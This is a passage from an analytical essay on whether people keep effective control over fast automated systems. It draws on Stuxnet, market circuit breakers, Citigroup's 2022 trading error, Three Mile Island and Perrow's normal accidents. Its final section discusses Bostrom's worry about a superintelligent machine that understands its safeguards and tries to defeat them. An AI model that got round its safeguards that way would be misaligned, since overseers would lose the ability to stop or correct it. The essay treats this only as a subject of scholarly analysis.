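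The makers of fast16 built it to spread inside the target's network but not beyond. It escaped public notice until a leak mentioned it in 2017, which might mean this limit worked, unlike Stuxnet's. But the evidence is thin, because researchers have found only one sample and don't know how many computers it infected.

Fast16 also shows signs that people revised it between releases. It could tamper with up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its makers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers may have gone back to the older version when their results looked wrong, and that the makers responded by targeting it too. If so, someone was watching the engineers and noticed when they tried to check their results.

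### Lindsay's argument and the missing recall

The political scientist Jon Lindsay interpreted Stuxnet chiefly through the human effort behind it. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), he argued that cyber weapons slightly favour strong countries because they are so complex to prepare, disputing the idea that they let weak countries threaten strong ones cheaply. He also argued that "considerable social and technical uncertainties" may limit their revolutionary potential. In a later talk at the Hertie School in Berlin, he described Stuxnet as part of two decades of discreet campaigns rather than a single event.

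The technical studies support his point about the effort involved. Symantec thought the work might have taken five to ten core developers six months, plus managers and testers. The developers needed the plant's design documents, a replica of its control equipment, and digital certificates stolen from two companies so that Windows would accept the worm as legitimate software. Langner is convinced that they also tested it on working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because an empty centrifuge would have reacted differently. They kept revising the worm, and one version from June 2009 infected its first computer about 12 hours after they compiled it.

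Stuxnet is very strong support for the origin claim. People chose the target, spied on it, rehearsed the attack and revised it over several years. Mindell could fairly call this a wrapper of human control. The makers even had some control in the stronger sense over the campaign as a whole, since they changed their method when they wanted to and could have stopped releasing new versions. As with the Patriot, people could limit the series of attacks but could not correct one in progress.

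Once a copy of Stuxnet was on a controller, its makers could rely only on the predictions they had made when they wrote it, and these went out of date. Langner describes the pressure attack as so closely fitted to the plant that a small change there could have made it useless, or crashed the controller and exposed the whole operation. Iran did later change the number of centrifuges in each group. Someone with a live connection could have noticed the change and adjusted the attack. The dependence on intelligence that Lindsay emphasises was therefore a weakness as well as a sign of human involvement.

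Whether Stuxnet's makers had effective control depends on what they were trying to protect. If it was other people's factories, they seem to have had control, because they could specify beforehand what the weapon would attack, unlike a soldier who lays a landmine. But that control depended on the worm's description of its target being right in all 100,000 copies. If another plant had matched it, the makers couldn't have called off the attack there either. They could only have warned the victim, which would have revealed them.

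The operation lost its secrecy in June 2010. Langner suspects that the attackers no longer cared much about secrecy by then, since the 2009 version was far easier to detect and publicly demonstrating the weapon had benefits. He admits that he can't tell whether they intended the exposure.

The makers also could not control what others learned from the worm. Anyone with an infected computer had a copy to study, and the 2009 version still contained the unused code for the pressure attack, which gave Langner his best evidence for identifying the target. Langner accepts that building Stuxnet took a government's resources, but he thinks attackers with much less could reuse its methods against easier targets, such as power stations with standard equipment. His view is in tension with Lindsay's view that complexity protects defenders.

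## Limits set in advance as a form of control

Stuxnet's makers gave the worm an end date because they couldn't count on being able to stop it later. Stock exchanges and banks use the same idea every day. A preset limit is a rule, fixed in advance, that makes a system pause, stop or refuse without a human decision at that moment. Someone who accepts that people are too slow to supervise certain machines can still argue that people control them:

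1. People cannot act fast enough to supervise some machines while they run.
2. People can foresee some of the conditions in which those machines become dangerous.
3. A machine can enforce a limit when those conditions arise.
4. People therefore keep control through the limits they set.

The claim about speed is clearly true of a worm that doubles every few seconds. It is less true of Knight Capital, whose staff had several minutes to save the firm. A limit would have helped there too, because it works even when people are slow, confused or distracted. The argument for limits therefore depends mainly on whether people can foresee which limits are needed and enforce them. American stock markets are a good test of both, because they have used public limits since 1988 and have had to revise them several times.

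### How circuit breakers and price bands work

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all American shares and share options after a steep fall in the S&P 500 index. The exchanges and the securities industry's self-regulatory body describe it in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). If the index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent at any time closes the market until the next day. A computer checks the index every second, and nobody has to approve the halt.

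A price band restricts one security at a time. Regulators approved the bands in May 2012, and the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market* (2019) names the flash crash as the kind of event they are meant to soften. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, describe the version in force in 2015. Each share had a reference price, which was normally its average price over the last five minutes. For a large company, trades during most of the day had to stay within 5 percent of it. If the reference price was $40, the lowest permitted price was:

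$40 × 0.95 = $38

Suppose the price band for a $40 share had a lower limit of $38. If the cheapest offer fell to $38 and stayed there for more than 15 seconds, trading in the share would stop on every exchange for at least five minutes. During the flash crash, a stop-loss order could sell a $40 share for $17, a sale that no exchange could have completed with this band in place.

The exchanges updated the reference price whenever the five-minute average had moved by at least 1 percent. If the average slipped to $39.60, the floor dropped to $37.62. A share could therefore lose much more than 5 percent over an hour without triggering a trading pause. The band slows a fall in price without limiting its total size, which makes sense because a company's shares sometimes lose value for good reason.

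### Choosing the level of a limit

The people who set the market-wide circuit breaker have had trouble deciding what counts as dangerous. The exchanges adopted it after October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 percent in a day. They defined the triggers in points and set the first at a fall of 250, which was then about 12 percent of the index. As share prices rose over the next decade, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the first trigger to 350 points in January 1997, but that October it halted trading after a fall of only 4.54 percent. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. After the market reopened, prices kept falling, and a second halt closed it for the day.

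The industry concluded that the limits had been too low. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the triggers at 10, 20 and 30 percent. Even the lowest trigger was too high for the flash crash, when the Dow fell about 9 percent. A 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading that afternoon either, because the rules didn't allow a halt at that level after 2:30 p.m. and the steep fall began at 2:32. The exchanges then lowered the triggers to today's levels and allowed the first halt later in the day.

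People foresaw the general danger, a fall so steep that buyers disappear. They could not foresee the right threshold or the right time of day, and they learned of each mistake from the event that exposed it. The exchanges have had few chances to learn because such events are rare. The MWCB Working Group counted only 16 days since 1962 on which the S&P 500 fell at least 7 percent below the previous close.

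### The halts of 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, American share prices dropped steeply at the opening, after worries about China's economy had set off a worldwide fall. This was the first severe test of the new limits, and the market-wide breaker did not trigger, apparently because of the data it used.

The S&P 500 officially fell 5.2 percent that morning, below the 7 percent trigger. But a widely traded fund that holds the same 500 shares fell 7.8 percent, and its holdings were down 8 percent at the latest prices. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the summary of an SEC staff research note that explains the gap. The index generally uses prices only from the exchange where each company is mainly listed. The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares partly by hand, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of the index companies listed there. For the rest of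 those companies, the official index was still using Friday's closing prices.

The breaker therefore relied on outdated information, as did the factory operator whose screen showed the tank as it had been 30 seconds earlier. An automatic limit removes the delay of human judgement but still needs accurate information. It is hard to say whether a halt would have helped, because the fund had risen above its opening price by 9:40.

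The price bands, by contrast, stopped trading repeatedly. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's count of 1,278 halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that investors buy and sell like shares. The affected products averaged more than three halts each, while about 80 percent of all exchange-traded products had none. An exchange executive quoted in Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan Erroneous Revamp* (2016) gave a higher total of 1,529.

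Repeated halts suggest that five minutes was often too short for buyers to return. A fund's fair price depends on the prices of the shares it holds, and nearly half of the underlying shares had not started trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. A trader who can't value a fund's holdings has good reason not to bid for the fund. Late openings were only part of the problem, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, even though the shares it holds had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy found that a rush of trading and a shortage of standing offers both contributed. Funds with the largest jumps in volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and funds with the largest drops in standing offers were five times as likely.

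Most of the funds that paused had their first pause before 9:45, when the bands were twice their normal width, so tight bands alone do not explain the pauses. Some in the industry still wanted fewer halts. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports a survey in which fund providers, market makers and exchange officials agreed that the rules had to change but disagreed on how.

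The exchanges later amended the rule to allow more time to find buyers. Under the amendment (Federal Register, 2017), a pause lasts until the share's main exchange has reopened trading, even if this takes more than 10 minutes, and nobody may resume trading without a price band.

### The halts of March 2020

The market-wide breaker worked as designed in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. It stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, each time after the index fell 7 percent, and the exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities each time. On 16 March the index reached the trigger at 9:30:01, one second after the market opened, which was too fast for any official to have made the decision in time.

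The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-Mini trades, was slower. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped the related contracts by hand about a minute later. Roughly 4,400 contracts traded during those delays. The exchange's five-second pause in 2010 was automatic, but that rule was triggered by activity in the exchange's own market, not by a halt elsewhere.

It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed the market. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they appeared to do so without causing harm. Its main evidence is that prices moved less from second to second after trading resumed, and that reasonable numbers of buyers and sellers took part in the reopening. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, similarly reported that share returns stabilised after the halts. Investment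 Executive adds that the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which makes trading more expensive.

Both studies come from organisations whose members run the halts, and neither had a comparison with the same mornings without halts. Prices might have steadied anyway after the first rush of orders. The breaker's purpose was to keep the fall orderly, so the S&P 500's 12 percent loss on 16 March is not evidence that it failed, especially as investors were reacting to real news about the pandemic.

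### Whether a nearing halt speeds up selling

A publicly known limit can change the behaviour it is meant to restrain. An investor who expects trading to stop when the market has fallen 7 percent may hurry to sell at 6 percent, and if enough investors do the same, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The strongest evidence in the American debate that selling intensifies as prices near a limit came from China, whose new circuit breaker halted trading on its first day, as The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports. In 2016 a group of advisers to the SEC cited signs that this had happened there as prices neared a 7 percent limit, and recommended raising the first American trigger back to about 10 percent.

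The MWCB Working Group rejected this advice after March 2020. It noted that the index fell 6.07 percent on 11 March without reaching the 7 percent trigger, and 12.18 percent on 16 March without reaching the 13 percent trigger. On all four days with a halt, the index later fell further than 7 percent, which the group took as a sign that the trigger did not itself draw prices toward it. The one member who had also served on the advisers' panel changed his mind about the advice.

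The group's conclusion is reasonable for the 7 and 13 percent triggers, but the test is weak. The magnet effect concerns how quickly people sell just before a halt, and where prices settle afterwards is little evidence of that. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was hardly any trading time before them to study.

The length of the halt probably matters too. Traders have a much stronger reason to rush to sell if a halt may last until the next day than if it lasts 15 minutes. In 1997 the second American trigger was close to the first and closed the market for the rest of the day, and the industry came to believe that this had added to the selling after the first halt. The 20 percent trigger still closes the market for the day, but no fall has reached it, and the group drew no conclusion about it.

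### Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022

A preset limit and a human warning can be compared directly in a trading error at Citigroup's London firm on 2 May 2022, because the same order was subject to both. Two British regulators fined the firm, and each published a detailed account titled *Final Notice* (2024). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

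A trader who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The trader did check the size. But a data feed was unavailable, and the software used a default price of −1 instead of $7,684.40. Multiplying 58 million units by −1 gave −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure for a sale. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

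The firm's order system had two kinds of safeguard. A hard block cancelled an order, and no trader could override it. A soft block displayed a warning that the trader could dismiss. At 8:56 a single window displayed 711 messages, 65 about hard blocks and 646 soft warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. A soft limit of $100 million applied to the value of the whole basket, but because of the missing data the system displayed only a message that the value could not be found.

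The trader dismissed all the soft warnings at once. A final confirmation window then showed a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK". The figures below come from the FCA and are rounded.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
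| Suspended by other automatic controls after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled everything at 9:10, though that was still 24 times the intended sale. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the start, and the firm lost $48 million.

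The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of sales that the trader had ordered, while the 646 soft warnings stopped none. Clearer warnings might have worked better, since few people would read 711 lines, but a short confirmation window showing the enormous total also failed to stop the trader. One incident can't prove that warnings are useless, but it does show why a block is more dependable once someone has misunderstood the situation, because it doesn't rely on that person's attention.

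The automatic controls had serious gaps, all of which people could have closed beforehand. The hard block on value was set at $2 billion for each stock separately, so a basket of 349 stocks could have reached $698 billion without triggering it. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the firm did not install one in London until eleven days after the accident. According to the FCA, such a block would have cancelled the whole order.

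Another control suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, the month of the American trading halts, because the pandemic was making prices swing sharply. Nobody reviewed the change until after the accident two years later, in which the control suspended only eight orders. The change was sensible at the time, but a limit can become unsuitable when conditions return to normal.

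The people assigned to monitor the trading were no more effective than the warnings. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While Citigroup's own sell orders were being executed, that desk was calling colleagues and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate risk team used software that had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

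The trader finally stopped the sale. At 9:07 the trader opened a separate risk system, expecting to see a holding of about $1 billion, but the desk was $800 million short and the short position was growing rapidly. Cancelling the order took another three and a half minutes and several attempts. The automatic controls and the slow selling schedule gave the trader time to act while the error was still small enough for a late correction to matter, but the trader also needed information that contradicted the first mistaken check.

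### Rules on limits, stop functions and human judgement

Financial regulators already require both kinds of protection. Under the British rules that Citigroup broke, a firm's trading systems must have "appropriate trading thresholds and limits" and must prevent the firm from sending erroneous orders. The European Union's regulation on algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, requires firms to block orders that exceed preset prices, values or volumes. Firms must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders, and must generate real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Rule 15c3-5, which Knight broke, similarly requires American brokers to block excessive orders.

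A kill function speeds up only the last part of a person's response. It would have shortened the three and a half minutes the Citigroup trader spent cancelling, but not the 11 minutes before the trader noticed anything. The five-second alerts are meant to shorten that earlier period, but Citigroup's system produced 284 alerts within about six seconds of the orders' arrival, and the staff who received them did not act.

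US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander might exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to switch on an air-defence system that then fires by itself.

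The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the period, area and other constraints that its commanders and operators intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or request operator input before continuing. Such a preset limit could stop a weapon from attacking after its mission ends. It would not have saved the Tornado, which was inside the area the Patriot crew was defending and arrived while the battery was meant to be active.

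Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand the systems' limitations, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and interrupt the systems with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state. The Act's preamble adds that, where appropriate, providers should build in constraints that the system itself cannot override.

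These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and delayed them until December 2027. They would not have covered any of the cases discussed here, because the Act excludes military systems and does not list share trading as a high-risk use. It is too early to know how regulators will judge a working stop button whose user has too little time or information to press it. The phrase about a safe state matters because some systems have no such state. A trading program can stay halted until an engineer is available, but halting an air-defence battery may leave its crew exposed to an incoming missile.

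### Dangers that a limit can cover

A preset limit can guard against a danger that people can express as a quantity, such as dollars at risk, percentage fall or hours of operation. The machine must also measure that quantity accurately, and stopping must be safer than carrying on.

A cap on Knight's total position would have worked whatever the fault, just as a household fuse protects the wiring whichever appliance fails. But people have to choose the right quantity to limit. Citigroup's limit on each share failed, but a limit on the whole basket would have worked because it would have applied to the total exposure the firm wanted to protect.

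Some dangers don't show up in any quantity the system measures. The computer's record of the Tornado looked like the record of a real missile, so a rule about speed or direction would have confirmed the mistake. At Natanz, Stuxnet falsified the readings that an alarm would have used. Limits on how many missiles a battery could fire, or how many centrifuges could fail before the plant shut down, might have contained the damage. But these limits would have allowed some losses first, and a battery that ran out of permitted shots could not have defended anyone.

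A limit also requires someone who can enforce it. An exchange can refuse a trade because every trade passes through its computer. The Morris worm spread without passing through any central computer that could have blocked it.

A preset limit therefore gives people control over a fast machine only to the extent that it caps the harm they care about. They do not control any harm the limit leaves uncapped, however carefully they chose the limit. Without this qualification, the conclusion that people "keep control" is too broad, although the harm a limit does cap may be most of what matters to a bank or an exchange.

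### Who answers for what nobody foresaw

When a danger gets past every limit, the organisation that deployed the system is usually in the best position to answer for it. It chose the setting, benefited from the speed and could have used the system on a smaller scale. British regulators fined Citigroup, not the trader, a total of about £61.6 million. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls and earlier incidents had exposed weaknesses in them. In one of these, in 2018, the firm lost $2.7 million after sending only part of a linked pair of orders.

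Citigroup could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the danger, since its New York desk already had the missing block. Knight is a fairer test, because no reasonable engineer would have predicted the combination of a moved counter and a reused flag. Blaming someone for failing to predict it would be hindsight, but a firm can be held responsible for running a system without a cap on the losses any fault could cause. It can set that cap without knowing what the fault will be, and can take as much time as it wants to decide.

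Where no cap is possible, more of the responsibility falls on whoever decides to release the machine, as it did in the court's ruling on Morris. Designers share the responsibility if they hid a weakness or overstated a limit's strength, as do regulators who accepted a limit without asking for evidence that it worked. Assigning responsibility identifies who has to explain afterwards why they thought the risk was acceptable, but it doesn't give anyone control over the unforeseen harm.

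## Whether the cases refute the thesis

In none of the five cases did the people nominally in charge meet every condition for effective control.

| People nominally in charge | Predicted the failure | Had accurate information | Time to act | Could stop the system | Had authority to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew (Tornado, 2003) | No | No | About a minute | Yes | Yes |
| Knight Capital's staff (2012) | No | Partly | Several minutes | Yes, but had no procedure | Probably |
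| Market regulators (flash crash, 2010) | No | No | A few minutes | Partly | Divided between agencies |
| Robert Morris (worm, 1988) | No | Partly | Hours | No | No |
| Operators at Natanz (Stuxnet) | No | No | Months | Yes | Yes |

Nobody in the table predicted the failure, but the other things they lacked differed from case to case. Morris had hours to act but no way to reach his worm's copies. The operators at Natanz had months and could have shut the plant down, but the readings on their screens were wrong. Speed made several of the failures worse, but was not a factor in all of them.

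### The argument against the control claim

On the stronger reading of Mindell's thesis, the control claim, people can guide or stop an automated system while it still matters. The cases support this argument against it:

1. These systems did serious harm before people could correct them.
2. The people in charge had not predicted the harm, and no limit set in advance kept it small.
3. People have effective control over a system only if they can correct it before it does serious harm, or have limited the harm beforehand.
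4. So the people in charge did not have effective control.
5. Yet people had designed and released every one of these systems, and in some cases others were watching as the harm occurred.
6. So human involvement did not secure control.

The claim of serious harm is strongest for the Patriot, which killed three allied airmen, and for Knight, which survived only because investors rescued it. It is weaker for the other cases. Most share prices recovered within minutes of the flash crash, the Morris worm deleted nothing, and public evidence doesn't establish how many centrifuges Stuxnet broke. Stuxnet also fits the argument awkwardly because its makers wanted the damage. They used a program to take control from the operators at Natanz, which Mindell could reasonably call hostile human control.

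These weaknesses don't affect the logic much. The control claim covers every automated system, so one sound counterexample refutes it, and the Patriot and Knight cases each provide one. But the two cases don't show that human oversight is useless, or even that it usually fails.

### People wrote and deployed every system

People set all of these events in motion. Programmers chose the Patriot's criteria for recognising a missile, Knight's staff left old code on a server, and Morris released his worm on purpose. A defender of the thesis can cite these facts, but they support only the weaker origin claim, already accepted above.

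The defender might instead argue that control belongs to an organisation over many years, not to the operator at the console for one minute. The US Army chose the Patriot crew's training and equipment, and those choices largely determined what the crew did when the Tornado appeared.

An organisation controls a system only if the people who can intervene get the information they need in time. Army tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified objects, but the crews' training never included these warnings.

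Treating human origin as human control can also lead people to blame the wrong person. If someone is always in control, someone must be at fault after every accident, and the easiest person to blame is whoever was nearest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

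One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. It developed in several steps:

- Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, as its designers had planned.
- A relief valve opened to release pressure and then jammed open, so cooling water drained away.
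- Backup pipes should have replaced the water, but after a routine test two days earlier someone had left a valve closed. Nothing in the control room indicated this.
- The operators had no direct gauge of the cooling water and had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps.

More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's management but wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she argues that they did so because the control room gave them false information, and that its designers and the plant's managers were responsible for that.

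Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France flight 447. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does and the aircraft still crashes, only the pilot is left to blame. Yet on flight 447 the automation made recovery harder. The nose rose so steeply that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the stall warning started again.

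In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. Uber's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's factory-fitted automatic braking did not work while that software was driving. The safety driver at the wheel was looking down shortly before the impact. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

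Some of the five cases fit Elish's idea better than others. The closest match is the Army board's recommendation to reprimand the Patriot's tactical director for not aborting a missile that he had never meant to launch. The SEC, by contrast, penalised Knight rather than the technician who missed a server. The rules had already made the firm responsible for its controls, so it was harder to shift the blame onto an employee.

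Elish also gives a counterexample. The Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, but its technicians largely escaped blame because the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already held the manufacturer responsible. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicised accident. She also stresses that she is writing about public perceptions of blame, which may influence courts but are not the same as legal liability.

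Elish cites Mindell's book in support of her work, and the two agree on a good deal. Like her, he blamed the crash of flight 447 partly on the abrupt handover and the poor displays. The danger is that someone who hears his conclusion that full autonomy is a myth could easily infer that the person on duty must have been in control.

### Bad management and Perrow's normal accidents

Many of the failures look like ordinary bad management. Knight had no automatic cap on its total position, and the Patriot crew had never practised recognising a friendly jet that looked like a missile. A critic could say that these cases discredit the two organisations but not the idea of human control.

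However, anyone who says that people would have had control with better training admits that they did not have it. The cases do not refute a different claim, that people can always secure control of a system if they manage it well enough. This claim is more plausible than the original, but much less reassuring to anyone who has to rely on an organisation as it is actually run.

Charles Perrow rejected even this weaker claim. He developed his theory of normal accidents from Three Mile Island, where a jammed valve, a closed valve and a misleading tank reading interacted in ways the operators could not understand quickly enough. Min and Borch explain that he thought a technology was prone to such accidents if it had both complex interactions like these and tight coupling, where each part's output feeds directly into the next with little slack.

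A line of dominoes is tightly coupled but simple, because anyone can see what will fall next. A wedding involves plenty of unexpected interactions, but there is usually time to deal with them. Perrow was concerned with technologies that combine tight coupling with unexpected interactions. He called their accidents normal, not because they are frequent, but because they follow from the structure of the system, often without any human error.

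Perrow was also sceptical of safety devices. Each one adds parts that can interact in new ways, and it may make people overconfident. He thought the only remedy for some technologies was to give them up, and he wanted the United States to close all its nuclear power plants.

Perrow's account competes with both Mindell's account and the regulators' account of Knight. Mindell treats control as something engineers can achieve through good design, and the SEC expected managers to achieve it through proper checks. If Perrow was right, adding people or checks may add another way for the system to fail. The Patriot standby rule supports his view, because the human step that commanders added set off the second shoot-down.

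Perrow's theory explains some of the cases much better than others. It suits the flash crash better than Knight, whose staff had time to step in. Morris's mistake was also foreseeable, because he could have discovered the weakness of his one-in-seven rule with a rough calculation. Stuxnet was sabotage, so a theory of accidents explains little about it. Perrow himself used the label "normal accident" sparingly. According to Min and Borch, he denied that the 2008 financial crisis was one and blamed financiers' wrongdoing instead.

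Perrow's opponents, who study high-reliability organisations such as aircraft carriers, take nearly the opposite view. Two of them, Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, attribute these organisations' good safety records to five habits. Staff look for small failures and report them, resist simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from trouble, and let the most knowledgeable person decide, regardless of rank. Knight did the reverse after its loss in 2011, examining only the system that had failed.

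In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) criticise both schools for narrow definitions, ambiguous concepts and confusing reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its designers specified, while a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable harm. The Patriot computer that classified the Tornado as a missile was reliable in this sense, since it applied its criteria correctly. The criteria were wrong, so making the computer more reliable would not have prevented the error.

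Min and Borch tested both schools' ideas by studying automated trading. Between 2017 and 2020, they and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions, most of them firms that specialise in algorithmic trading. They also visited one of these firms, Tyler Capital in London, three times. It has about 50 staff and trades futures using strategies that a machine-learning system devises. The managers let the researchers observe meetings and read 324 pages of confidential documents, including reports on past incidents.

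The firms Min and Borch interviewed generally tested new strategies on past data, increased the amounts they traded gradually, and had kill switches. Min and Borch want trading firms to adopt the habits of high-reliability organisations as well, partly to prevent collapses like Knight's. But they also conclude that, in some conditions, a careful firm can make the market less stable. In the flash crash, for example, firms paused trading, which protected each of them but took buyers out of the market. Min and Borch therefore think that good practice inside firms will not be enough unless regulators also deal with the connections between firms.

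Tyler Capital is an unusual firm. Its managers agreed to let the researchers name it, and they seem to hope that it will set a standard for the industry. Min and Borch think it has probably gone further than most of its competitors. Its procedures still failed to prevent some incidents, and the staff described these openly, which makes the study more credible.

Their conclusion is the best reply to anyone who blames the flash crash on bad management. Many of the firms that withdrew were well managed, and withdrawing was part of managing their risk. The complaint about management is largely correct for Knight and the Patriot, but it explains why the people in charge lacked control and doesn't show that they had it.

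### Stanislav Petrov and the successes nobody counts

All five cases are failures, so they can't show how often people fail. The best-known success involved Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air-defence forces. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he correctly called it a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the warnings.

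Petrov doubted the computer because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew the warning system was new, and ground radars detected nothing. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable evidence. Their one independent check, the identification signal, seemed to confirm the computer's mistake. The comparison suggests that Petrov succeeded because he had information from outside the system, not simply because he was a human in the loop.

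It is harder to say whether he had effective control or made a good guess. He later admitted he had never been completely sure. No one knows what would have happened if he had reported an attack, because the people above him would have decided whether to launch, and they might also have had doubts.

Petrov's success doesn't establish the control claim, because the claim covers every automated system, including those where oversight failed. The objection is much stronger against a different conclusion, that human supervision isn't worth having. Establishing that conclusion would require knowing how often supervisors prevent harm, and their successes leave few records. Nobody holds an inquiry when an operator correctly ignores a false target or a trader cancels a mistaken order in time.

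Many failures also go unrecorded. Min and Borch cite research estimating that American markets have about fourteen small flash crashes every trading day, most of which attract little attention. Automation also has uncounted successes. Elish, who criticizes how people assign blame for air crashes, points out that highly automated aircraft have made flying significantly safer overall. Nobody could therefore calculate a fair success rate for people or machines from famous incidents such as those involving Petrov and the Patriot.

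### Vehicles, expeditions and other machines

Mindell drew his evidence from submersibles, aircraft and spacecraft, and the five cases come largely from other fields, so he could fairly object that markets and malware are not his subject. All five cases took place before he published *Our Robots, Ourselves* in 2015, so they don't show that later developments made his argument outdated.

He worded the thesis as a claim about all machines. If he meant only expensive vehicles that their owners want back, the thesis is more plausible, but it then offers little guidance about a trading program or a worm.

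Narrowing the thesis wouldn't remove all the counterexamples either. The Patriot is similar to the military systems he studied, and flight 447 comes from his own book.

Mindell's empirical finding that people add human approvals as the stakes rise holds up better. Commanders added such approvals after both Patriot accidents. But after the flash crash, American regulators added automatic halts for individual shares and required brokers to block excessive orders automatically. Mindell might count these rules as another form of human control because people wrote them, but they take effect without anyone deciding at the time. His finding probably holds for machines slow enough for people to approve their actions first.

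### What writers on AI risk inferred

Some of these cases have become standard examples in arguments about artificial intelligence. In *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that would far exceed human intelligence, the philosopher Bostrom (2014) retells the flash crash at some length and draws several lessons from it. One is that simple programs can have complicated effects when they interact. Another is that a sensible instruction can become disastrous if it rests on an assumption that stops being true, as the mutual fund's did when high trading volume no longer meant plenty of buyers.

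Grossi (2016), reviewing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, quotes his remark that "the algorithm just does what it does", however appalled people may be by the result. Grossi adds that a program can be dangerous without malicious intent. The exchange disputed the central role that Bostrom gives the mutual fund, but his lesson about assumptions would hold even if the fund were only one of several causes.

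Bostrom also noticed that automation helped end the crash. People had programmed the five-second pause beforehand because they expected some events to be too fast for anyone to handle. He took this as an early sign that the safety of very capable machines would have to depend on automatic safeguards rather than real-time human supervision.

The trading programs in the flash crash were fast but not especially clever, as Grossi acknowledges, and none of them tried to get round the pause. The crash is good evidence that people can lose control of simple machines, but much weaker evidence about how a superintelligent machine would behave if it understood its safeguards and had a reason to defeat them, which is the problem that most concerns Bostrom. Grossi suggests that large numbers of simple programs might be as dangerous as a single superintelligent one, and the crash bears more directly on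 that possibility.

Scharre drew nearly the opposite practical lesson for weapons. He accepted Perrow's view that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable over a long enough period. Better design, testing and training make them rarer but do not eliminate them. He therefore focused on how much damage a weapon could do before somebody stopped it, and warned of "mass fratricide" if many weapons that chose their own targets failed in the same way at once.

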